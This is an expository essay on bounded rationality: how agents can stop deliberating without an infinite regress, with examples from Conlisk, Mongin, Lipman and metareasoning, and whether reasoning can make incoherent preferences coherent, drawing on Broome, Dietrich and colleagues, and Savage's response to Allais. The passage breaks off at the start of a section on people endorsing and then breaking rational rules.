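*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, by the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1987), describes an agent that starts out imperfect and directs its own reasoning. Its state at any moment consists of beliefs, desires and intentions, along with comparative attitudes about what is more likely, better or more urgent. A step of reasoning can change any of these attitudes, including the agent's preferences.

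Doyle considers it ideal but infeasible for the agent to choose every step by expected utility. Much of its reasoning is therefore automatic and follows what he calls laws of thought, which are standing intentions about the agent's own mind that it carries out whenever they apply. The agent starts with some of these laws and later adopts others, which can amend the earlier ones.

Many of the laws Doyle discusses require an agent to hold attitude x if its state includes everything in set A and nothing in set B. For instance, an agent could adopt a rule to believe that its car will start if it believes that the car is in the garage and doesn't believe that the battery is flat. If it then learns that the battery is flat, the rule no longer supports the belief that the car will start.

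An agent can decide whether a rule like this is worth having by comparing costs. Every morning Doyle assumes that his car works and doesn't inspect it first. Let p be the probability that it works, c the effort of packing and starting it, and C the much larger effort of a full inspection. By his calculation, making the assumption is better than inspecting the car if

pC > c.

If the inspection takes 30 minutes and packing and starting take 2, he should inspect the car first only if the chance that it works is below 1 in 15. Doyle observes that the designers of most AI systems of the time made such calculations and built in the results, but he thinks an agent could make them for itself.

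Doyle allows the agent's attitudes to be incomplete or inconsistent. Incomplete attitudes may fit more than one set of utilities and probabilities, so an option's expected utility may have a range of values. Doyle counts an option as rational only if its lowest value is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. Suppose one job has an expected utility between 4 and 7, and another between 5 and 6. Neither job meets this test, so the agent has to adopt temporary likelihoods or preferences before it can choose rationally. If its attitudes conflict, it picks a consistent subset and acts on that. It may pick a different subset next time, so its behaviour can look incoherent over time even though each act has a coherent basis.

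An agent can make choices without being fully coherent, and it can become more rational by degrees. Doyle calls one agent more rational than another if, given the same knowledge, it acts on a stronger set of consistent preferences. Adopting new laws of thought also makes reasoning take less effort, much as a novice who has to think through every step becomes an expert who performs most of them automatically. But better reasoning doesn't always lead to a better choice. A chess program that searches one move deeper may abandon the right move for a wrong one.

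Doyle's account is a mathematical framework, and the AI systems he surveys implemented only parts of it. The framework leaves open which preferences should guide a revision. The agent could use its present preferences to rank the states it might move to. Or it could accept only a state whose own preferences would rank that state at least as highly as the alternatives, though this is a weak test, since a fanatic may also approve of being one. Doyle writes that agents who choose their own development must ask "By whose values?", and that the answer is the values they have inherited or adopted. How far an agent can improve itself therefore depends partly on the values it starts with.

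## Can an agent decide how to decide without an infinite regress?

Doyle's agent could decide whether to inspect its car by comparing the effort of an inspection with the chance that the car works. It needs to estimate that chance, and it could guess in a second or spend an hour going through old repair bills. Choosing between these methods is another decision, so the agent needs a procedure for making it. If it has to choose that procedure too, it needs another procedure for that choice.

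An agent that adopts a decision procedure uses some procedure to choose it. If the agent had to choose that procedure as well, and so on without end, it could never begin. Lin (2014) calls this the regress problem of deciding how to decide. People do stop, usually after a step or two, and the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there.

### Optimising once more

One response, like Good's type II rationality, treats thinking as just another cost. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that also takes account of the cost of solving P. Say a company has to set a price. P asks which price X gives the greatest profit, Π(X). The company can reuse last year's price for nothing or put effort into analysis, which tends to bring its price closer to the best one, with some random error. If each unit of effort costs C,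 then F(P) asks for the amount of effort T that maximises

E[Π(X(T))] − C × T,

where E stands for expected value and X(T) is the price the company arrives at after effort T. The company should stop when one more unit of analysis would cost as much as it is likely to bring in. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this an optimally imperfect decision.

But solving F(P) also takes effort, which the formula leaves out. Including that effort gives a third problem, F(F(P)), which leaves out the effort of solving F(F(P)). Conlisk asks why a company that can't find the best price should be able to find the best amount of effort, which is often harder to find. He suggests that economists study P and F(P) and ignore the rest for now. That seems sensible for someone describing a company from outside, but the company still needs some way to set T.

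Suppose an agent is choosing a pension. At the first level of deliberation it compares pensions, at the second it looks for a better way to compare them, at the third it looks for a better way to find such methods, and so on. Deliberating at each level uses up 1 unit of value, and the first four levels improve the agent's final choice by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units.

| Levels completed | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
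|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

An observer who knew these figures would stop after the second or third level. The agent doesn't know them, but suppose it can check what the next level would gain, and each check reduces its net gain by 0.5. It checks before the first and second levels, goes ahead both times, and has a net gain of 3. A third check shows that the third level would add nothing to its net gain, so it stops with 2.5. It would have done better to go through all four levels without checking, even though the fourth would have been a waste.

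Checking is sometimes the better choice. If every level gained only 0.5, an agent that went through all four would lose 2, while one that made a single estimate first would stop after losing 0.5. So whether an estimate is worth making depends on gains that the agent hasn't yet estimated. It could investigate that first, but doing so would also use resources.

### When a regress is harmless

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that an infinite regress was enough to refute a theory. If every intelligent act had to come from intelligent planning, he argued in 1949, the planning would need planning of its own. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) replies that some regresses are harmless. Two players can each know the rules of a game, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on forever, without contradiction. For decisions, Mongin's test is whether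 the decision principle keeps giving the same recommendation from some level on.

He argues that optimisation can fail this test, using a simple version of a model he had developed with Bernard Walliser. A firm has to decide how much to produce at each possible wage, and it pays programmers that same wage to work out a rule for doing so. A rule costs more to work out if it contains more distinct output levels.

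Suppose the firm should produce 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. If wages turn out to be low, the firm would have saved money by commissioning the simpler rule "always produce 100", and if they turn out to be high, by commissioning "always produce 60". But choosing between these simple rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two answers, so the firm could save money by simplifying that rule too. The same is true at every level, so the regress never ends unless the best output is the same whatever the wage.

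In this example the firm can produce the same amount throughout and change only how it arrives at that amount, so it's not clear why the firm should mind. Mongin argues more generally that counting the cost of a calculation can also change the output. He adds that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and he offers the regress as an argument against optimisation, not an impossibility theorem. Even so, his model shows that an instruction to optimise everything, including the optimising, may not pick out any particular procedure.

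### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that a similar regress does settle if it describes the agent's options rather than the steps of its thinking. In his example, you choose between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. As with Savage's digit of π, the answer follows from what you know, but you haven't computed it. Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state of the world. You consider both answers possible, although one is logically impossible, and a computation lets you rule it out.

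He builds up your options in levels:

- Level 0 contains the two prizes, together with your uncertainty about which is worth more.
- Level 1 adds procedures for reducing that uncertainty. A procedure starts with either an action or a computation. After each possible result of a computation, it specifies an action or another computation.
- Level 2 deals with your uncertainty about the procedures themselves. You may not know how long a computation will take or whether your calculator can do it, and you could find out more before you start.
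- Each higher level adds ways to reduce the uncertainty that came in with the level below.

Let U(O) be your uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be all the options you have once you include every way of reducing that uncertainty. The set is a fixed point if

O = D(U(O)).

At a fixed point, the options already include every way of thinking further, so another level would add nothing. Lipman then assumes that the agent chooses whichever option seems best to it. He thinks a model of limited rationality has no real alternative to this assumption, since it's hard to explain why anyone would see one option as the best and take another.

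Levels 0, 1, 2 and so on don't generally lead to a fixed point, even when all of them are combined. For example, a procedure could start with a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then do one about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, because at each level some of its computations are still to come, but it becomes an option once all the levels are combined.

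Lipman's solution is to continue the construction past all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. Far enough along, any procedure assembled from the earlier levels already belongs to one of them, so the next level adds nothing. He proves that such a point always exists under two main conditions. Adding options must not change how the agent sees the ones it already had. There must also be some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many of the levels' uncertainties a single computation can draw on. Without a limit, the agent would always have more computations available than its uncertainty could cover, and no such point would exist.

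The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions. Each computation must have finitely many possible results and depend on finitely many of the levels' uncertainties, and each procedure must have a maximum number of steps. Real computers seem to meet these conditions, but the fixed point still combines infinitely many levels.

No agent could work through the whole hierarchy, and Lipman doesn't expect one to. The modeller builds it to describe the agent's situation, and the agent only makes the final choice. The proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point for a particular agent. It takes the agent's view of its options as given, even if that view is mistaken. Lipman points out that the view could depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. An agent with 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but may miss this if the better one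 is in row 20,000 instead.

In the pension example, Lipman's agent starts with an impression of how much it would gain from each level of deliberation. If it wrongly thinks that four levels are best, it will go through all four and, by Lipman's definition, will have chosen optimally. Lipman therefore answers the charge of inconsistency by showing that a modeller can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing among all its ways of thinking. But this doesn't help the agent find out when to stop. It stops because of its first impressions, which the model doesn't explain.

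### Computations as actions

Computer scientists have looked for a practical method for agents. In metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, the agent treats each computation as an action that uses resources. A computation doesn't change the outside world, so it is useful only if it might lead to a better choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work from the 1960s, including I. J. Good's work on chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in the late 1980s.

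Let μ be the expected utility of the option that looks best now, μ′ the expected utility of whichever option looks best after the computation, and c the computation's cost. If the agent has to act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

E[μ′] − μ − c.

For example, a chess player can make a safe move worth 5 or sacrifice a piece. The sacrifice is worth 9 if the opponent has no good reply and 0 otherwise, and the player thinks these equally likely. The safe move looks better, since the sacrifice is worth 4.5 on average. Analysing the opponent's possible replies would show whether the sacrifice works, but it lowers the player's payoff by 0.2. Before subtracting that 0.2, the player would get 9 half the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of 7. The analysis is therefore worth 7 − 5 − 0.2 = 1.8.

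The player can rarely be sure that one computation will be enough, but considering every sequence of computations that might follow would take far too long. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) therefore had their program evaluate each step of its search as if it were the last one before acting. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

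The assumption fails when the agent needs more than one computation to change its mind. Suppose the opponent has two possible replies to the sacrifice, and each has an independent 50% chance of refuting it. The sacrifice is now worth 9/4 = 2.25 on average. If the player analyses one reply and finds nothing wrong, the average rises only to 4.5, so the safe move still looks better. A player who looks one step ahead concludes that the analysis would lower the expected value by 0.2 without changing the move, and plays safe.

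A more patient player would analyse the first reply, and then the second if the first is harmless. There is a 1/4 chance that both are harmless. In that case the player gains 9 − 5 = 4 by sacrificing, so the expected gain is 1. The expected deduction for analysis is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3, which leaves a net expected gain of 0.7.

Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever it finds a computation worth doing, the best policy also keeps computing. They also prove that, if every computation has the same positive cost, the best policy eventually stops with probability one. The average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. A particular deliberation can still run longer than any limit set in advance if the results keep cancelling each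 other out.

But finding the best policy takes computation too. Suppose an agent must choose between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation reduces its payoff by c. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 22 if c is 0.01, and that the time needed to calculate this policy grows no faster than 1/c². If c were ten times smaller, working out how many simulations to run could take a hundred times as long. Their model deducts nothing for this calculation, so the regress remains.

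The single-step assumption makes the calculation short enough to do during a game. Russell and Subramanian explain that Russell and Wefald also showed how to do some of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how useful a computation will be. Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that such approximations are optimal.

A program can also learn to estimate the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses two limits on this value. The improvement from the best sequence of computations is at least the improvement from acting immediately after the first one, and at most the improvement from perfect information. For the sacrifice with two replies, these limits are 0 and 1. The program learns to combine such quantities into an estimate, and it came close to the best possible performance on three problems. It was still worth using after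 the researchers accounted for the computation used in metareasoning.

### Three ways to stop

An agent can stop at a fixed point because it has no further options to consider. On Lipman's account, it chooses from everything available, including every way of thinking about how to think. But it doesn't choose the impressions it uses to compare these options, and nothing else guides its choice. An agent that acted purely on instinct would fit his description as well as one that had thought carefully for years.

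A built-in default could instead tell the agent to deliberate for two levels and then act. Mongin describes a routine of this kind, which optimises up to a certain level and then keeps whatever rule the level below recommends. The regress settles immediately, but he warns that the routine may be grossly inefficient.

A fixed rule can still choose well. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, compares such a rule to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. His more encouraging example is a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes. So stopping can be rational even if the agent couldn't show that it is. In the pension example, a default of two levels earns the full 4. But in an easier problem where the first two levels gain 1 and 0.5, the same default loses 0.5.

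An agent doesn't choose the default rule that ends its deliberation. A designer may have chosen it, as in bounded optimality, or it may have evolved. The agent can still choose many of its other procedures. It could later replace the default too, but only by relying on another rule that it hasn't chosen in the same way.

The agent could also learn a habit of stopping. Conlisk concludes that something other than optimisation, such as learning or adaptation, seems necessary to escape the regress. If the agent had to make many decisions like the one about the pension, it could try different amounts of deliberation and record the results. One, two, three and four levels would give it 3, 4, 4 and 3.5, so it would learn to stop after two or three without estimating the gains in advance. By trying each amount once, it would lose a total of 1.5 compared with choosing the best amount every time, which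 is a small loss if it has hundreds of such decisions ahead.

This works only if the decisions are similar enough. Conlisk says that for an agent to learn the best amount of deliberation, the problems must stay hard enough that thinking takes effort, the best amount must stay the same, and the agent must settle on it. He calls these conditions delicate. Someone who has learned from buying shoes and kettles that a few minutes' thought is enough may spend far too little time choosing a house.

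A learned habit depends more on the agent than a default does, because the agent learns the procedure from its own results, and different results would have led it to a different one. But the agent starts with a way of learning that it didn't choose, which determines how much it experiments and how quickly it gives up on a habit. It could learn to do these things better, though it would need some way of learning to do that. The economist Leif Johansen wrote that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds", and this seems to be true of learners too. But their intuitions can improve. A person who notices that they dither over restaurant menus and rush into contracts can change both habits, while relying on a sense of what matters that they may question later.

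## Can reasoning turn incoherent preferences into coherent ones?

An agent that stops deliberating at a sensible moment may still have conflicting preferences. If reasoning is a route to rationality, it should be able to resolve these conflicts, but decision theorists rarely describe how. The philosopher John Broome complained in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) that writers on rationality "seem to think that they have finished their job" once they have described what rationality requires. They apparently assume that anyone who knows of a requirement can reason their way to meeting it, and Broome asked whether this is true.

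In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) formalized Broome's account and proved that reasoning can satisfy some kinds of rational requirement but not others. In their model, reasoning can add the preferences that follow from those an agent already has, but it can't remove a conflict between them. It also provides no safe general method for forming a preference where the agent has none.

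### Broome's account of reasoning

For Broome, rationality concerns how your beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together at one moment, while reasoning is something you do over time. You call some of your attitudes to mind and form a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to you. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. You could say to yourself:

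> Rather Cardiff than Bangkok. Rather Bangkok than Amsterdam. So, rather Cardiff than Amsterdam.

You now prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, even if you had never compared them before. You needn't know which rule you followed, or even have the concept of a rule, just as a child can work out what follows from two beliefs without knowing what a belief is. If the rule is bad, you are still reasoning, but incorrectly.

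Other processes change people's attitudes too. Music can give you a desire, and a desire can make you drop a conflicting intention without noticing. Broome doesn't count these processes as reasoning, because they happen to you and reasoning is something you do.

On this account, reasoning starts from attitudes you have and ends in a new one, so it can't start from the lack of an attitude or remove one you already have. Reasoning is also explicit, so you must be able to put each step into words. You can express a preference by saying "rather Cardiff than Bangkok", but you can't express the lack of a preference in the same way. If you say "I have no preference between Cardiff and Dublin", you express a belief about yourself.

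### Reasoning in attitudes and about them

In *Reasoning in attitudes*, Dietrich and Staras (2022) contrast reasoning in attitudes, as in the holiday example, with reasoning about attitudes. You would be reasoning about your attitudes if you said, "I prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so I prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam." The conclusion is a belief about yourself, and it's false if you have never formed that preference. A friend could draw the same conclusion about you without changing what you prefer.

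Reasoning about attitudes works only if the attitudes follow some pattern, though the pattern can be irrational. If Ann always intends the opposite of what she thinks she ought to do, and she thinks she ought to pay her taxes, you can infer that she intends not to pay them. But the usual logics of preference and belief describe rational agents, so their conclusions are reliable only for people whose attitudes are already rational. Dietrich and Staras find this ironic, since reasoning in attitudes matters most for people whose attitudes aren't. A proof that every rational agent has transitive preferences doesn't show how an agent might acquire them.

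### A model of attitudes and rules

The formal model has four main parts:

- A mental state is an attitude towards something, such as the belief that it is raining or a preference for Cardiff over Bangkok. All of an agent's mental states at one time make up its constitution, C.
- A reasoning rule is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of premise states and c is a conclusion state. If C contains everything in P, the rule adds c to it. Otherwise the rule changes nothing.
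- A reasoning system, S, is the set of rules an agent follows. The agent applies them until none of them adds anything new, and the result is written C|S. The order in which it applies them makes no difference.
- A theory of rationality is a set of constitutions that count as rational. A requirement of the theory is a condition that all of them meet.

Most familiar requirements are of three types.

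| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | An agent that has every state in P also has c | An agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam |
| Consistency | An agent does not have every state in F at once | An agent does not prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and also Bangkok to Cardiff |
| Completeness | An agent has at least one state in U | An agent prefers Cardiff to Dublin, prefers Dublin to Cardiff, or is indifferent |

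The transitivity axiom is therefore a closedness requirement. Economists seldom need to state the example of consistency as an axiom, because they usually define strict preference from a single relation, "likes at least as much as". An agent strictly prefers one option to another if it likes the first at least as much as the second but not the other way round, so it cannot strictly prefer each of two options to the other. Dietrich and colleagues treat strict preference and indifference as separate attitudes, so their agents can hold both preferences at once.

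Their main example is choice without uncertainty, but their theorems hold for any theory of rationality, and so also for expected utility theory.

### What reasoning can guarantee

A reasoning system achieves a requirement if an agent who uses the system ends up meeting the requirement, whatever constitution (set of mental states) the agent starts with. Dietrich and colleagues also want reasoning to preserve consistency. They call a constitution consistent if an agent could become rational just by adding states to it.

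**Closedness.** For any theory of rationality, some reasoning system achieves all the closedness requirements and preserves consistency. For each requirement of the form "an agent that has every state in P also has c", give the agent the rule (P, c). When the agent has finished reasoning, it meets all these requirements. If its initial constitution was consistent, that constitution was part of some rational constitution, C\*. Since C\* is rational, it already contains everything the rules could add, so the agent's constitution remains part of C\* and therefore stays consistent.

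This system has far more rules than anyone could learn. People can usually reach the same result with a few simple rules, though they need more steps. The theorem would be trivial if consistency didn't matter, because an agent with every possible rule would acquire every possible attitude and so meet every closedness requirement.

No reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement, because reasoning only adds states. An agent that starts with all the states in a forbidden set still has them after reasoning.

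**Completeness.** Some reasoning system achieves every completeness requirement, but only by risking inconsistency. For example, an agent could have a rule with no premises, such as "always come to prefer Cardiff to Dublin". If it already prefers Dublin to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff, this rule gives it circular preferences.

A cleverer system of rules wouldn't help, as long as each state that could fill the gap might conflict with some other attitudes. To meet the requirement, an agent with no attitudes at all would have to form one of these states, m, from nothing. Any other agent with the same rules will form m too, because extra attitudes never prevent a rule from applying. One such agent will have consistent attitudes that conflict with m, so reasoning will make it inconsistent.

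In a later paper, *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) conclude that no reasoning system achieves full rationality, except under a theory so permissive that it would count someone with every possible attitude as rational. To achieve full rationality in this sense, a system must lead to it from every starting point, but an agent with a lucky starting point could still reason its way there.

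### Four holiday destinations

The holiday example illustrates all three results. Write ≻ for "preferred to", and suppose the agent starts with

Cardiff ≻ Bangkok and Bangkok ≻ Amsterdam.

The agent violates transitivity because it doesn't yet prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. It also violates completeness, since it has no attitude about that pair. The transitivity rule adds Cardiff ≻ Amsterdam, which repairs both faults. This is compatible with the theorem about completeness, because here the agent's other preferences happened to determine how it should rank the two cities.

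Suppose the agent also prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff from the start. Its preferences then form a cycle, and the transitivity rule applies three times.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cardiff ≻ Bangkok, Bangkok ≻ Amsterdam | Cardiff ≻ Amsterdam |
| Bangkok ≻ Amsterdam, Amsterdam ≻ Cardiff | Bangkok ≻ Cardiff |
| Amsterdam ≻ Cardiff, Cardiff ≻ Bangkok | Amsterdam ≻ Bangkok |

The agent now prefers each city to both of the others. The model also allows the same option to be used twice, so the agent concludes from Cardiff ≻ Bangkok and Bangkok ≻ Cardiff that it prefers Cardiff to Cardiff. It ends up with nine preferences, which satisfy transitivity but include directly opposed preferences about every pair of cities, although it began with none.

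The full set of rules from the closedness proof would make things even worse, because the agent would acquire every possible attitude. No rational agent has circular preferences, so it is trivially true that every rational agent with this circle also has attitude c, whatever c is. The proof therefore supplies a rule for every c. Similarly, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction.

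If the agent without the circle, which ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, has no preferences about Dublin, it could coherently place Dublin in any of seven positions: above all three cities, below all three, in either of the gaps between them, or level with any one of them. Nothing in the agent's attitudes favours one position over another. The agent can't reason its way to a first comparison between Dublin and another city, but if photographs of Dublin made the agent prefer it to Cardiff, the transitivity rule would put Dublin above Bangkok and Amsterdam too.

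### Giving up a preference

One way to avoid the consistency theorem is to argue, as the philosopher Daniel Drucker did in 2021, that reasoning can remove attitudes as well as add them. Suppose you believe that it's raining, and an argument convinces you that it isn't. You gain one belief and lose another, and according to Drucker you express both changes when you state the conclusion. Dietrich and colleagues reply that only the new belief is explicit. They attribute the loss of the old one to an automatic process, and want to distinguish such processes from what a reasoner consciously controls.

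The dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. You worked through the argument yourself and it changed your mind, so it seems natural to credit your reasoning with both changes. If Drucker is right, an agent can remove a conflict by its own reasoning.

But an agent with circular preferences would still have a problem, because each row of the table contains an argument against one of the agent's original preferences. If it starts with the first row and drops Amsterdam ≻ Cardiff, it will rank Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. If it starts with the second row and drops Cardiff ≻ Bangkok, it will rank Bangkok first, Amsterdam second and Cardiff third. If it starts with the third row, it will rank Amsterdam first. All three rankings are coherent, so the agent's choice of holiday may depend on which pair of preferences it happened to think about first.

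### Reasoning about one's own preferences

The agent could instead notice that its preferences are circular and conclude that it ought to stop preferring Amsterdam to Cardiff. This is the agent's own reasoning, but its conclusion is only a belief about what it ought to prefer. The old preference remains, and it now conflicts with this belief as well as with the agent's other preferences.

Perhaps the agent could then form an intention to drop the preference. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, consider a general rule of this kind, by which an agent who believes that rationality requires a certain mental state comes to intend to have it. The rule is hard to apply because decision theory rarely requires one particular state. For example, it forbids circular preferences but doesn't specify which preference to drop. Broome also doubts that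 people can form a preference just by intending to, at least if preferring something means judging it better or wanting it more.

Believing in a requirement also doesn't give you a rule for meeting it. Even if you're sure that a rule would make your preferences more coherent, you can't reason with it unless its steps seem right to you.

An agent could carry out the intention indirectly. Broome mentions visiting a hypnotist, following a programme of self-persuasion and, in science fiction, taking a pill. He doesn't count any of these as reasoning, but an agent may have good reasons to use such a method, just as a smoker may have good reasons to buy nicotine patches. The agent then chooses to change its preference, although something other than reasoning changes it. An agent that could rewrite its own preferences would have a more direct method.

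### Choosing between conclusions

To fill a gap, an agent may have to choose one of several equally good conclusions. The classic case is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't decide. Broome's solution is to give the ass one rule that leads to an intention to go left and another that leads to an intention to go right, and let it choose which to follow. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing stops it from following both, which would leave it with two conflicting intentions and no way to give up either by reasoning.

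Dietrich and Staras look for ways to stop after one conclusion. Their example is a traveller who intends to visit Venice and believes that boat and train are the only ways to get there and are equally good. They describe four possibilities:

- The traveller reasons to a broad intention to take a boat or a train, and later narrows it down, either by choice or automatically.
- The traveller reasons partly from not having an intention yet. Once they intend to take the boat, they can't reason this way again. Broome's account doesn't allow this.
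- The traveller decides on the boat. If they start to reason towards the train, they remember the earlier decision, and the second conclusion no longer seems right.
- The traveller looks inward, notices that they haven't decided yet, and uses this belief as an extra premise. The belief becomes false as soon as they decide.

In the last two cases, the traveller can do everything consciously, so the choice can be entirely their own. The fourth case also shows how reasoning about one's attitudes can help with reasoning in them. The traveller can't reason from the lack of an intention, but if they introspect first, they can reason from the belief that they lack one. Dietrich and colleagues grant that an agent could reach completeness by reasoning if reasoning can involve such choices.

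The agent in the holiday example could then choose a place for Dublin. It would have to work out the consequences of each choice before making the next. Otherwise it might put Dublin above Cardiff and below Bangkok and create a new circle. But forming a preference by arbitrary choice is odder than forming an intention that way. The traveller can take the boat without liking it more than the train, but if the agent puts Dublin above Cardiff for no reason, it's not clear that it would rather go there. Dietrich and Staras also find it harder to identify convincing cases of choice when reasoning stays within one type of attitude.

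The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposes that we stop treating incomplete preferences as irrational, though some theorists worry that they leave an agent open to exploitation. His proposal removes the need to rank Dublin, but it doesn't help the ass, which lacks an intention. The ass's preferences are already complete, since it is indifferent between the bales and prefers either to starving.

### When a preference disappears by itself

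Broome thinks automatic processes normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways reasoning could trigger such a process. It could undermine the grounds for an attitude, making the attitude disappear. It could produce a new attitude that stops an old one from being renewed, as when you come to believe it's sunny and your belief that it's raining fades. Or a conscious conclusion could displace an attitude you had without ever having thought about it.

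Leonard Savage described something like this happening to him. Over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences are the usual pattern in Allais's example, and they violate Savage's own theory.

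Savage later thought about the choices again, this time imagining a lottery with 100 tickets. The second choice then looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The first choice is the same except that both gambles pay $500,000 in the last column. That column again gives no reason to prefer either gamble, so both choices reduce to one between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would rather have the $500,000, and concluded that he preferred the 11% chance of $500,000 after all.

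Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct this as reasoning in attitudes. Savage had a preference on the assumption that one of the first eleven tickets would win, was indifferent on the assumption that a later ticket would win, and thought that one of the first eleven might win. He formed the new preference from these attitudes, without using any premise about what rationality requires. He then had two opposed preferences about the same pair of gambles, and in the reconstruction the old one disappears automatically. Savage had written that when he noticed circular preferences in himself and looked at them side by side, at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

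So Savage formed the new preference by reasoning, but he didn't lose the old one that way. He influenced the loss only by choosing to think about the gambles as tickets. Dietrich and colleagues compare this to a shopper on a tight budget staying out of an expensive department store. The shopper can't choose which desires the store would arouse, but can choose whether to go in.

Dietrich and colleagues think Savage favored his new preference over the old one because he approved of the ticket description, which fits the way his theory represents uncertainty. They reject the explanation that he favored it because he had reasoned his way to it, since he had reasoned from a preference for the certain $500,000 that was itself an automatic reaction. He still felt drawn to his original choices.

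Other people may not share Savage's approval, and psychologists have tested whether arguments like his persuade them. Someone who found Allais's description as natural as Savage's could follow all of Savage's reasoning, notice the conflict, and give up the new preference instead of the old one.

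## Do people adopt rational rules after argument or experience?

Savage was an unusual test case for the argument because his first choices violated a theory he had written himself. When he switched from the 10% chance of $2,500,000 to the 11% chance of $500,000, he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Allais drew the opposite lesson from the same choices. Mongin (*The Allais paradox*, 2019) stresses that Allais meant them as a normative argument, about "the rational man" and not "the real man". If Allais was right, thoughtful people should stand by these choices even after hearing the case for independence. People's first choices can't settle this, so several experimenters have given people an argument or a rule and then let them choose again.

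### Who decides what counts as an error

Savage conceded that preferences, being subjective, can't be mistaken in the ordinary sense. To explain what he meant, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling. But then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and decides he was about to make a mistake.

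Dietrich and colleagues think the same psychological mechanism is behind both cases. A 90% chance of missing a fortune feels much like an 89% chance, but a 1% chance of missing it feels very different from no chance. Allais's wording encourages the first comparison, and Savage's tickets encourage the second. This explains why the two descriptions produce different preferences, but not why one of the preferences is an error. The car buyer could just as well conclude that refusing to buy the radio separately would have been too stingy.

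In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a way of behaving is rational for someone if they don't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. This sense of "rational" is usually called subjective rationality, and it differs from coherence and expected utility. Suppose two people make Allais's choices and hear Savage's argument, and only one of them regrets the second choice. The pair of choices was then subjectively irrational for that person and subjectively rational for the other. Gilboa wanted decision theorists to "preach" the classical theory, and to count it as a successful normative theory if their listeners then wished to choose differently.

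Whether behaviour counts as rational under this definition depends heavily on what happens when the argument is explained. Someone who doesn't understand the argument will feel no regret, so their behaviour counts as subjectively rational. Someone who changes a choice to please a confident professor may only appear convinced. An experiment has to distinguish these people from those who understood the argument and accepted or rejected it.

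### Arguing with people about their choices

In one of the earliest studies, Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave people decisions that tended to produce violations of the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). The participants found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct violations of it. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) note in *Reconsidering mistakes* that this early work used small samples, put little or no money at stake and had experimenters guide the discussion. It's hard to know how many participants would have changed their answers without an experimenter present.

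Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices of Allais's kind, gave them written arguments for and against those choices, and let them choose again. Few people changed their choices, and violations of independence persisted. The study was weak evidence by itself because it was small and involved no real payments, but Bayle and colleagues report that two recent, much larger experiments have replicated the result.

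Five years later, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they realise that their preferences are inconsistent. Tversky's own experiment doesn't fit this claim well, at least for independence. But an argument about one pair of gambles may be a poor way to introduce a general rule. People might see the point of the rule more easily if they considered it before they had a choice to defend.

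### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

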